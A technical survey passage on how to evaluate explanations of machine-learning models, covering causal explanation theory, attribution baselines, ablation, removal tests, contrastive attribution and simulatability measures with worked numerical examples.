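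Gärdenfors's theory has another flaw, which *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes, citing earlier work by Urszula Chajewska and Halpern. If anything explains E, then "E and some unrelated fact" also explains E, with the greatest possible explanatory power. By this measure, "the model wrote 'Mary' and it is raining" is an excellent explanation of why the model wrote "Mary". Any test that scores explanations only by how well they help someone predict the answer likewise favours explanations that include the answer.

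### Explanations relative to what an observer considers possible

Halpern and Pearl require an explanation to cite a cause, and they represent the observer's knowledge as a set of situations that the observer considers possible. A fact X explains an outcome E relative to this set if it meets four conditions:

1. E is true in every situation the observer considers possible, so the observer accepts that it happened.
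2. In every one of these situations where X is true, X is sufficient to cause E.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no part of it would meet the second condition alone.
4. X is true in at least one of the situations and false in at least one other, so the observer does not already know it.

One of their examples is a forest fire that needs two arsonists to drop matches, or else some other cause such as lightning. An observer who knows this, and knows that the forest burned, is left with five possible situations:

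| First arsonist drops a match | Second arsonist drops a match | Lightning strikes |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes |

"Both arsonists dropped matches" is an explanation, and so is "lightning struck". "The first arsonist dropped a match" is not, because it is also true in the third row, where lightning caused the fire. If the observer learns that there was no lightning, only the first row remains possible, and the observer can work out that both arsonists were responsible. By the fourth condition, nothing is then left to explain.

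Halpern and Pearl also grade a partial explanation X by its goodness, which is the probability that X was a sufficient cause, given that X is true. If the five situations are equally likely, "the first arsonist dropped a match" has a goodness of 2/3, because it was a sufficient cause in two of the three situations where it is true.

Judged by goodness alone, "there was oxygen" would be a nearly perfect explanation of the fire, provided the observer isn't quite certain there was oxygen. Halpern and Pearl therefore add explanatory power, which is the probability that E occurs with X as its cause, given X and what the observer believed before learning of E. Oxygen has little explanatory power because forests full of oxygen rarely burn. A falling barometer has no power to explain rain because it never causes rain, although Gärdenfors's measure gives it a high score. But more detailed explanations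 tend to have more power and to be less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl know of no obvious way to weigh power against probability.

More recent work extends this framework. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) requires at least one part of an explanation to belong to a cause, which may include further facts. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) assigns probabilities to the listener's possible situations and adds a speaker, treating explanation as a kind of conversation.

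The observer may be unsure what causes what, as well as which events happened. In an example that Halpern and Pearl borrow from Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. An explanation should supply whichever fact the observer lacks, either that he worked with asbestos or that asbestos causes lung cancer. People who ask about a model's answer have usually written the prompt themselves, so they need to learn how the model got from the prompt to the answer.

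The fourth condition causes trouble for researchers who have the network's weights and the prompt. Together these determine the output and every activation, so strictly speaking only one situation is possible and the researchers have nothing left to learn. Yet they are the ones who most want an explanation. Páez objects to the novelty requirement on similar grounds, noting that scientists have often explained a known fact by working out an unforeseen consequence of theories they already accepted. He proposes separating the beliefs a person holds from those that merely follow from them. For a neural network, the background should then contain what the observer has worked out, not everything the weights imply.

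### What may count as relevant

Kitcher and Salmon argued against van Fraassen that, without limits on relevance, almost anything could explain almost anything. In their example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of where the stars and planets were that day would then count as an answer, and astrological theory might even predict the death from it.

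Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen does set a limit. Following Alan Richardson, they point out that he admits only factors that are relevant according to accepted science, and that context only determines which of those apply. Astral influence is not part of accepted science, so the right response is to reject the question rather than evaluate the answer.

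The reply deals with the example, but it makes relevance depend on what a community accepts. Lloyd and Anderson acknowledge that people with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence should not reject the question. They think this is right, because we can find out what is relevant only through our best theories. Kitcher and Salmon find this inadequate. They argue that either anything can count as an explanation, or van Fraassen must admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he denies.

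Interpretability researchers disagree about which parts of a network are relevant, so they cannot simply appeal to accepted science. They can instead intervene on the network, as Anthropic's researchers did with the features for Texas.

Letting people choose the background freely raises the same danger as letting them choose freely what counts as relevant. Someone who adds "if the moon was full, the model would write 'Mary'" to the background can make a full moon imply the output. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the background before they see the explanation.

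Background knowledge also affects how simple an explanation seems. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) account for it in two of their interpretability measures, an explanation's length and its probability before seeing the data. An explanation that refers to "attention heads" is much longer for a reader who must first learn what they are than for one who already knows.

### Baselines for attributions

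When a researcher scores how much each input contributed to an output, the background is a baseline, the set of values the inputs would otherwise have had. Suppose a model computes 3*a* + 2*b*, and we want to explain its output of 5 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.

| Baseline (*a*, *b*) | Score at the baseline | Difference to explain | Credit to *a* | Credit to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
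| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both rows are correct. Against the baseline (0, 0), *a* is the more important input. Against (1, 0), it has no importance, because its value is the same in the input and the baseline. Reporting "*a* contributed 3" without the baseline is incomplete, as is explaining why Sutton robbed banks without saying whether the alternative was honest work or robbing shops.

Credit is easy to divide here because the two inputs add up. If the score were *a* × *b* instead, then starting from (0, 0), changing either input alone would do nothing, and changing both would raise the score to 1. Whichever input we changed last would seem to deserve all the credit. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team, solve this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could change:

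credit to input *i* = average over all orders of (score just after *i* changes − score just before)

For *a* × *b*, each input gets 1/2. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them.

Many methods use a set of baselines, called a reference distribution, such as all the inputs in a data set. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly showed that the resulting Shapley value is the average of the values for each baseline separately. They read each of these values as the answer to a contrastive question: why did the model give this input this score rather than the score it gives the baseline?

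The average may not be a good answer to any of them. If half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0), *a* gets 1.5 on average, although it gets either 3 or 0 in each comparison. If *a* is 0 in half of the baselines and 2 in the other half, its contributions of +3 and −3 cancel out, and its average is zero. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend choosing baselines to suit the question and looking at how the contributions vary, as well as at their average. For example, an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan may want a comparison with similar applicants who succeeded, not with everyone who ever applied.

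### Inputs that go together

Researchers disagree about how to treat an input when they remove another one correlated with it. Suppose the inputs *a* and *b* are both 0 in half the cases in the data and both 1 in the other half. The model computes 5*a* and ignores *b*. We want to explain why it scores 5 when both inputs are 1, compared with its average score of 2.5.

One method keeps *b* fixed while replacing *a* with values drawn from the whole dataset. This gives *a* all the credit, 2.5, and *b* none. The other method draws only values of *a* that occur with the known value of *b*. Since *b* = 1 occurs only with *a* = 1, knowing either input is enough to predict a score of 5, so each input gets 1.25.

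Supporters of keeping *b* fixed object that letting the inputs vary together gives credit to an input the model never uses. The other side objects that keeping *b* fixed creates cases like (0, 1), which never occur. Such cases do no harm in this simple model, but a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike anything in its training data. For instance, replacing single words of a sentence at random often produces nonsense.

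In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Hugh Chen and colleagues concluded that whether to let the inputs vary together depends on the application. Keeping *b* fixed is better for judging faithfulness, because *b* is like the barometer in that it helps to predict the score without causing it. Letting the inputs vary together is suited to finding out which measurements carry information about the score.

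A well-chosen baseline, such as the matching sentence in which Mary is the giver, can avoid the unrealistic inputs, because both versions are ordinary English and there are no mixtures of the two.

### Four ways to remove a component

The same choice arises inside the network. A researcher can find out what an attention head contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something that lacks the information. The usual replacements are zero, the head's average output over a set of inputs (mean ablation), its output on a random input (resampling ablation), and its output on a matched prompt with one deliberate change (corrupted-prompt ablation).

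Suppose that a head adds 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" when "John" is the giver, and −1 when "Mary" is. Over equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, its average is 1. If later layers simply pass this contribution on, the four ablations give these results for a sentence in which John is the giver:

| Ablation | Replacement | Fall in logit difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
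| Zero | 0 | 3 | What if the head added nothing? |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | What if the head gave its average output for such sentences? |
| Resampling | 3 or −1 | 0 or 4, on average 2 | What if the head's output came from another such sentence? |
| Corrupted prompt | −1 | 4 | What if the head's output came from the sentence where Mary is the giver? |

A head may never output zero in normal use, even though zero seems the most natural meaning of "absent". In this example, the head adds 1 on average, whoever the giver is, and later layers may depend on such a constant. Zero ablation removes the constant along with the information about names, so a large effect may show only that the rest of the network depends on its usual input.

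Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the average can also be a value that never occurs, as in this example. Resampling uses only real outputs, but they come from a different sentence than the rest of the activations, so the network may receive contradictory information about who the giver is. Resampling and mean ablation can also have different average effects when later layers respond non-linearly.

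Comparison with a corrupted prompt answers the most specific question and is closest to Miller's comparison of two actual cases, but it can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. A head that detects that the sentence needs a name would give the same output on both, so swapping one output for the other would change nothing, even if the model could not write "Mary" without that head.

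The choice of inputs for an average or a random draw matters as much as the type of ablation, and both can change a whole circuit's score. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps most of what the sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. It suits the question "why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?". For "why 'Mary' rather than 'the'?", the average would have to include sentences that don't call for a name.

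## Testing which inputs mattered by removing them

If an attribution is right about which words mattered, removing those words should change the output. To test this, an evaluator records the probability of the model's output, ranks the input words by their attribution scores, deletes the top few and runs the model again. The evaluator can also keep only the top few words.

Jay DeYoung and colleagues gave these two tests their usual form in 2020:

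comprehensiveness = P(output, given the full text) − P(output, given the text without the cited words)

sufficiency = P(output, given the full text) − P(output, given only the cited words)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and an explanation cites certain words as the reason. If removing those words lowers the probability to 0.3, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.6. If keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.7, sufficiency is the drop of 0.2. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on the cited words, and low sufficiency, because those words almost account for the prediction on their own.

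The direction of the second score is easy to get wrong, and some researchers reverse the direction of both. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much of the output stays the same after each change, so a good explanation there has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

The scores also depend on how many words the evaluator removes. Sun averages the scores over several cut-offs, from the top one to five words in short texts and from the top 1% to 5% in long ones. Sun also uses the logarithm of the probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 counts the same as a fall from 0.09 to 0.03.

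### Why deletion can mislead

If we delete "Mary" from the sentence about Mary and John, the input becomes "When and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The probability of "Mary" will likely fall, but we can't tell how much of the fall comes from losing the name and how much from the broken grammar. An attribution method can therefore get a high comprehensiveness score by picking words whose deletion makes the sentence ungrammatical. The sufficiency test has a worse version of this problem, because keeping only the three names gives "Mary John John", which resembles almost nothing in the model's training data.

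Replacing words instead of deleting them avoids some of this damage, but the score then depends on the reference distribution the replacements come from. For images, Akter (2026) similarly notes in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that the replacement values, the shape of the regions and the order of removal can all change the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore scores every method with two kinds of replacement.

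Removing inputs is a less reliable test for language models that write long answers, because they can fill gaps from memory. If we delete the sentence that gives a famous person's birthplace, the model may state the birthplace anyway. *Sentence-Level Attribution* found that this limited the comprehensiveness scores of every method it tested on biographies. A score may therefore be low even when the model used the deleted sentence in its original answer.

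### Removing and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for the unfamiliar inputs in 2019. They called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and applied it to image classifiers:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
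4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

The new model was trained on images with such gaps, so the gaps alone should not cause errors. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the missing pixels held information that the remaining ones lack. Hooker and colleagues found that some popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

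The flaw is that ROAR tests a new model instead of the one we wanted to explain. In the earlier example, the model computes 5*a* and ignores *b*, which always equals *a* in the data, so the faithful attribution gives all the credit to *a*. If we remove *a* and retrain, the new model can learn to compute 5*b* and lose no accuracy, so ROAR gives the faithful attribution the worst possible score. ROAR measures which inputs carry information that no other input carries, regardless of which inputs the original model used.

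The new model can also learn to identify the class from the shape of the gaps. If an attribution method picks out beaks in pictures of birds and wheels in pictures of cars, the model can recognise a bird by a beak-shaped hole. ROAR is also impractical for large language models, because it needs a new model for each attribution method and each cut-off.

### How far the measures disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour opposite explanations even when the altered inputs are perfectly natural. Suppose a model classifies the short review "Good, not bad" and gives these probabilities:

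| Text the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Good, not bad | 0.9 |
| Good | 0.8 |
| Not bad | 0.7 |
| Good, bad | 0.5 |
| Not | 0.4 |

One explanation cites "good" and another cites "not". The first scores better on sufficiency (0.1 against 0.5) because "good" alone almost reproduces the prediction. The second scores better on comprehensiveness (0.4 against 0.2) because deleting "not" makes "bad" count against the film.

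Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. To compute the third, infidelity, an evaluator changes the input in many random ways and averages the squared difference between the output change the attribution predicts and the actual change.

The two measures can also rank methods differently in practice. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tested attribution methods on the language model Llama-3.1-70B. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first on average on a variant of comprehensiveness but not on a variant of sufficiency. Grad-ELLM was better at finding words whose removal changed the output a lot, while methods that concentrate their scores on a few words were sometimes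 better at preserving the prediction.

Researchers have mostly responded by reporting several measures. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares methods on six language models by comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity and the curve traced by deleting words one by one, although it uses only seven prompts. Adding a measure helps only if a method can fail it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another measure in use, which checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. Shapley values pass this check by construction, so passing it is not evidence that they are faithful.

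Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because "faithful" leaves several choices open: which altered inputs to compare, what response to count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. They think the explanation's purpose should determine these choices. For instance, lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Comprehensiveness suits checking whether the lender's model would have decided differently without those reasons, and sufficiency suits checking whether they were enough for a rejection.

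Many measures of explanations do not address faithfulness. An explanation can be short, stable and quick to compute, and still be false. Dembinsky and colleagues, who leave out user studies, classify their 41 groups of measures by seven desirable properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Of these, removal tests address fidelity.

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) explains why a network labelled a picture "teapot" rather than "vase" by listing concepts found in one picture but not in the most similar picture of the other kind. It scores these lists by length. The median list had about 17 entries when drawn from the strongest concepts that together make up a quarter of the total relevance, and about 100 when drawn from the weakest concepts that make up a quarter. This gap is almost inevitable,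 because it takes fewer strong concepts than weak ones to make up a quarter. Length also doesn't measure whether removing the listed concepts would change the network's label from "teapot" to "vase".

### Attributing the logit difference

All the removal scores so far compare the fact with every other outcome together. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to a specific foil. The simplest is erasure, which replaces a word's numbers with zeros and reruns the model:

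contrastive score of a word = (fall in the fact's logit) − (fall in the foil's logit)

Erasure scores a word by how much the logit difference between the fact and the foil falls when the word is removed. The other two methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. One adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The other multiplies the gradient by the word's own numbers, which also shows whether the word favours the fact or the foil. A single backward pass gives the gradient for all words, whereas erasure needs a separate run for each word.

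For the text "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution usually attributes this prediction mostly to "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next. The contrastive scores highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

Yin and Neubig first checked whether the word that should matter grammatically gets a high score. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". They used 12 sets of such sentence pairs and graded each attribution by the rank of the word that should matter, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The texts are short, so even random attributions do fairly well.

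| Attribution method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | – | 0.59 | – |

The improvement is consistent but modest. It is mainly evidence that the explanations are plausible, since the grammar rule identifies the input words the model should rely on, which may not be the ones it does rely on. When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, the contrastive versions had no clear advantage. In those cases, a faithful attribution might well highlight other words.

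In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning gave 4,000 guesses about which of two easily confused words GPT-2 had preferred. The sentences were balanced so that GPT-2 was right half the time. Without an explanation, the students guessed correctly in 61.4% of cases. Gradient times input raised this to 64.0%, and its contrastive version to 65.6%. Erasure raised it to 63.1%, and contrastive erasure to 64.6%. The students called ordinary erasure useful in 46.5% of cases and contrastive erasure useful in 64.9%, a much larger difference than the one in their accuracy.

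Contrastive scores can also show which foils have the same explanation. Yin and Neubig computed scores for 10,000 foils per word and grouped the foils whose scores were similar. When the fact was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself", presumably because the same gendered words in the text rule out all of them.

### Projecting onto the contrast

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work with a classifier's final activations instead of its input. The classifier computes each class's logit by multiplying these activations, *h*, by a list of weights for that class. The direction that separates fact from foil is therefore the difference between two lists of weights:

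*u* = weights of the fact − weights of the foil

logit difference = *u* · *h*

Projecting *h* onto *u* keeps the part of the activations that affects this contrast and discards the rest. Suppose the fact's weights are (2, 1), the foil's are (1, 1) and *h* is (3, 5). The logits are then 11 and 8. Since *u* is (1, 0), the projection turns *h* into (3, 0) and the logits into 6 and 3. Both logits fall by 5, so the difference between them is still 3.

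To score a word or a concept, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and measure the change in the fact's share of the probability that fact and foil have between them:

score = P(fact) / [P(fact) + P(foil)] before removal − the same share after removal

If removing a word lowers the fact's probability from 0.6 to 0.2 and the foil's from 0.3 to 0.1, the score is zero, because the fact's share of their combined probability is unchanged, even though its own probability has fallen by two thirds. That share depends only on the difference between the two logits, which the projection preserves, so the score is the same with or without the projection.

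Researchers masked words in the inputs to RoBERTa. The model had learned to handle masked words in training, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. To check the method against a known answer, they also put artificial tokens that distinguished particular classes into the training data. The method ranked those tokens and the matching foils highest.

One of Jacovi and colleagues' classifiers predicts a person's profession from a short biography, choosing from 27 options. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. When the researchers erased information about gender from the activations, the score for "paralegal" rather than "attorney" was 0.80. The next highest pair, "professor" rather than "teacher", scored 0.23. When they instead masked names and pronouns in the text, "paralegal" rather than "attorney" scored only about 0.11, still far above "paralegal" rather than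 "composer", at 0.0002.

Both interventions suggest that the classifier uses gender to tell paralegals from attorneys, which a test without a foil could easily miss. But their estimates of how much gender matters differ greatly. This may be because masking leaves other clues to gender in the biographies, or because erasing gender from the activations also removes information about the professions.

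### Contrastive attribution on current models

These experiments used short texts and models that are now old. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to real benchmark failures of Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, and to training checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model. In a benchmark of agent tasks, the prompts averaged 12,374 tokens. The fact was the first wrong token, and the foil was a token that would have led to a correct answer. They used AttnLRP to pass the difference between the two tokens' logits backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reached the words of the prompt.

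Finding the foil was a major obstacle. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the foil then had to put the model back on a correct path. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, making the wrong token more than about 2.7 times as likely.

| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable fact and foil |
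|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Agent tasks (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

About four fifths of the failures thus dropped out before attribution began. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method gives useful clues for some failures but does not work for all. Their strict selection favours mistakes that one token can repair, so the results provide little evidence about errors that build up over many steps or start from a wrong plan.

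### Smallest sets that keep or change an answer

Removing the top-ranked inputs can miss inputs that substitute for each other. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has a steady income and either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. Removing only the savings or only the guarantor doesn't change the decision, but removing both leads to a rejection.

Formal methods instead find whole sets of inputs. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that holding its members fixed keeps the answer the same whatever values the other inputs take. In this literature, a contrastive explanation is a minimal change set, meaning that some change to its members changes the answer while all other inputs stay fixed. Both are minimal in the sense that no smaller part of the set has the same property.

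| Kind of set | Sets for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient | {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} |
| Minimal change | {income} and {savings, guarantor} |

Every set in the first row shares a member with every set in the second. If a sufficient set and a change set had no member in common, we could hold the first fixed while altering the second, and the answer would have to both stay the same and change, which is impossible. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the smallest sets that overlap with every minimal change set, and vice versa. Software that has found some sets of one kind can therefore use them to search for the other kind.

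"Contrastive" has a weaker meaning here than in Lipton's or Miller's work, because any other answer counts as a change. In Miller's example, the number of legs is a minimal change set for "bee", even though it doesn't distinguish a bee from a fly.

For an image, such sets normally consist of pixels, which mean little to a reader. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use concepts such as "harbour" instead. They get a direction for each concept from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared space, and learn a mapping between that space and the activations of the model under study. They then erase sets of concepts from an image's activations and check whether the studied model's answer changes.

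300 concepts have far too many combinations to try them all. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the model's original answer into a different one, so they can check each candidate set with a single run. Their experiments give some support to this assumption, but where it fails, the explanations lose their formal guarantee.

They tested versions of CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs and satellite images. The search often found hundreds of explanations for one image. But in most of the groups they studied, such as all the pictures a model correctly labelled "cat", ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image except those for which even the full list of concepts failed to qualify as an explanation. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets.

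Some explanations made sense, such as "harbour" for a ship, but one of CLIP's five most common explanations for "ship" combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". Canizales and colleagues take such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant features. But erasing one concept can also alter others, so "sausage" may stand for some other property of the image.

### Explaining why a reward model prefers one response

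A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. This is what Miller calls a bi-factual question, because both responses exist. The explanations are short descriptions of behaviour, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context".

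A second language model, GPT-5-mini, grades each set of three descriptions. It sees the prompt and both responses, and knows which response is the target, but does not see the rewards. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities:

| Quality | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | All descriptions clearly separate the responses | At least one also fits the lower-scoring response | They do not separate the responses |
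| Scope | All are as general as the responses justify | At least one is somewhat too broad or too narrow | Most badly misjudge the scope |
| Direction | All correctly state which response shows more of the behaviour | At least one is unclear | Several have it backwards or do not state it |

This rubric checks only whether the descriptions fit the two responses, so a set of descriptions could get full marks even if the differences it describes have no effect on the reward model's score.

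He and colleagues therefore also edit the responses. In the ADD test, a language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and the reward should rise. In the REMOVE test, it removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, and the reward should fall. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a response raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the other response lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75.

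He and colleagues trained the explainer in two stages, first on descriptions written by GPT-4o and then to prefer descriptions that had passed both editing tests. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of responses. For the reward model FsfairX and an explainer built on Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Explainer | Selectivity | Scope | Direction | ADD | REMOVE | Both | Picks the higher-scoring response |
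|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| RewardExplainer, both stages | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

For the last column, the grader chose the response that better fit a description. After both stages of training, it chose the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time, yet fewer than half of the descriptions passed both editing tests. Many of the behaviours described may therefore be correlated with a higher reward without causing it. Across three reward models and three explainers, between 38% and 48% of descriptions passed both tests.

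The editing tests also have weaknesses. Any movement in the predicted direction, however small, counts as a success, and He and colleagues do not report how often unrelated edits would succeed. An edit can change more than the behaviour it targets. The original response about cattle was muddled and mentioned their "wings", so the reward may have risen because the new opening made the response more accurate.

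He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the reward models. They looked for descriptions of superficial behaviour, such as padding or a more confident tone, and trained the reward models on pairs in which the worse response showed that behaviour. On a test of resistance to such behaviour, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Skywork, a stronger reward model, rose from 76.9 to 78.0, compared with 77.6 for ordinary data.

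## Predicting what the model does on changed inputs

Removal tests work only for explanations that single out parts of the input. We can test any explanation, whether it is a heat map, a circuit or a sentence, by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. An observer predicts the model's outputs without the explanation and then with it:

score = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

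The subtraction removes credit for what observers could already guess. Researchers call the property being measured simulatability, because the observer simulates the model.

### Testing people before and after

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) made counterfactual simulation easier to run by showing people an edited input and asking them to predict the model's output for it.

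Hase and Bansal also measured how well people predicted the model's output without explanations, which they found missing from earlier studies. They never tested people on the inputs that the explanations were about. They also chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, so that participants couldn't predict its output just by working out the correct answer.

In their experiment, 32 undergraduates made 2,166 predictions about two small classifiers, one for film reviews and one for people's incomes. LIME, which attributes a prediction to individual features, raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from an average of 71%. A method that shows a similar known example raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. No other gain was statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, one significant result by chance would be unsurprising,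 so even these two gains are tentative.

In one failure, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and a method called Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule describes what the model does when "bittersweet" is present, so it did not help predict that the model would rate the edited review as negative. The students' ratings of the explanations also did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

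### Explanations that give away the answer

A written explanation can make prediction trivial by stating the answer. Suppose a model must choose whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. If its explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", an observer can pick the model's answer without reading the question.

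Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that about 85% of the explanations people had written for one data set, and 97% for another, leaked the answer in this way. They do not consider leaking a fault, since a good explanation often implies the answer. But they wanted to prevent it from dominating the score, so they proposed the following procedure:

1. Check whether an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation leaks.
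2. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group separately, compute how much the explanation improves predictions over the input alone.
3. Average the two results, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% for those 90 and falls from 60% to 50% for the other 10. The plain average is a gain of 35 points, but the adjusted score is (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 points. The adjustment limits the effect of leaking without removing it, because an explanation that repeats the answer still raises the score within its own group. Asking about different inputs, as Hase and Bansal did, solves the problem more completely.

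### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A language model writes new questions on which the explanation might bear. An observer then decides what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each, and the researchers put the same questions to the model:

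| New question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no |
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes |
| Can ostriches fly? | yes | no |
| Can bats fly? | none | yes |

The question about bats drops out because the explanation implies nothing about them. Chen and colleagues compute two measures from the rest:

precision = share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer

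generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Precision is 1/3 here. To measure the similarity of two questions, we can divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words like "can". Each pair shares only "fly" out of three distinct words, so the average similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

A narrower explanation, such as "birds of prey can fly", might lead to questions about hawks, falcons and kestrels. Precision would rise to 1 if the model answered "yes" to all three. Generality would still be 2/3, even though the explanation covers far fewer birds, because these questions share no more words with each other than the questions for the broader explanation did. Chen and colleagues also use a similarity measure that compares meanings, which might detect the difference.

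Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but also that it was not hard to find pork belly there. On yes/no questions of this kind, precision ranged from 77% to 84%, depending on the model and on whether it wrote its explanation before or after its answer. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, although raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.39). As a check, they made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

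However, precision does not measure uplift. An observer who had never read the explanation would probably have predicted the model's answers about penguins, sparrows and ostriches correctly, so the explanation made its readers' predictions worse. An explanation may also have high precision only because the new questions are easy.

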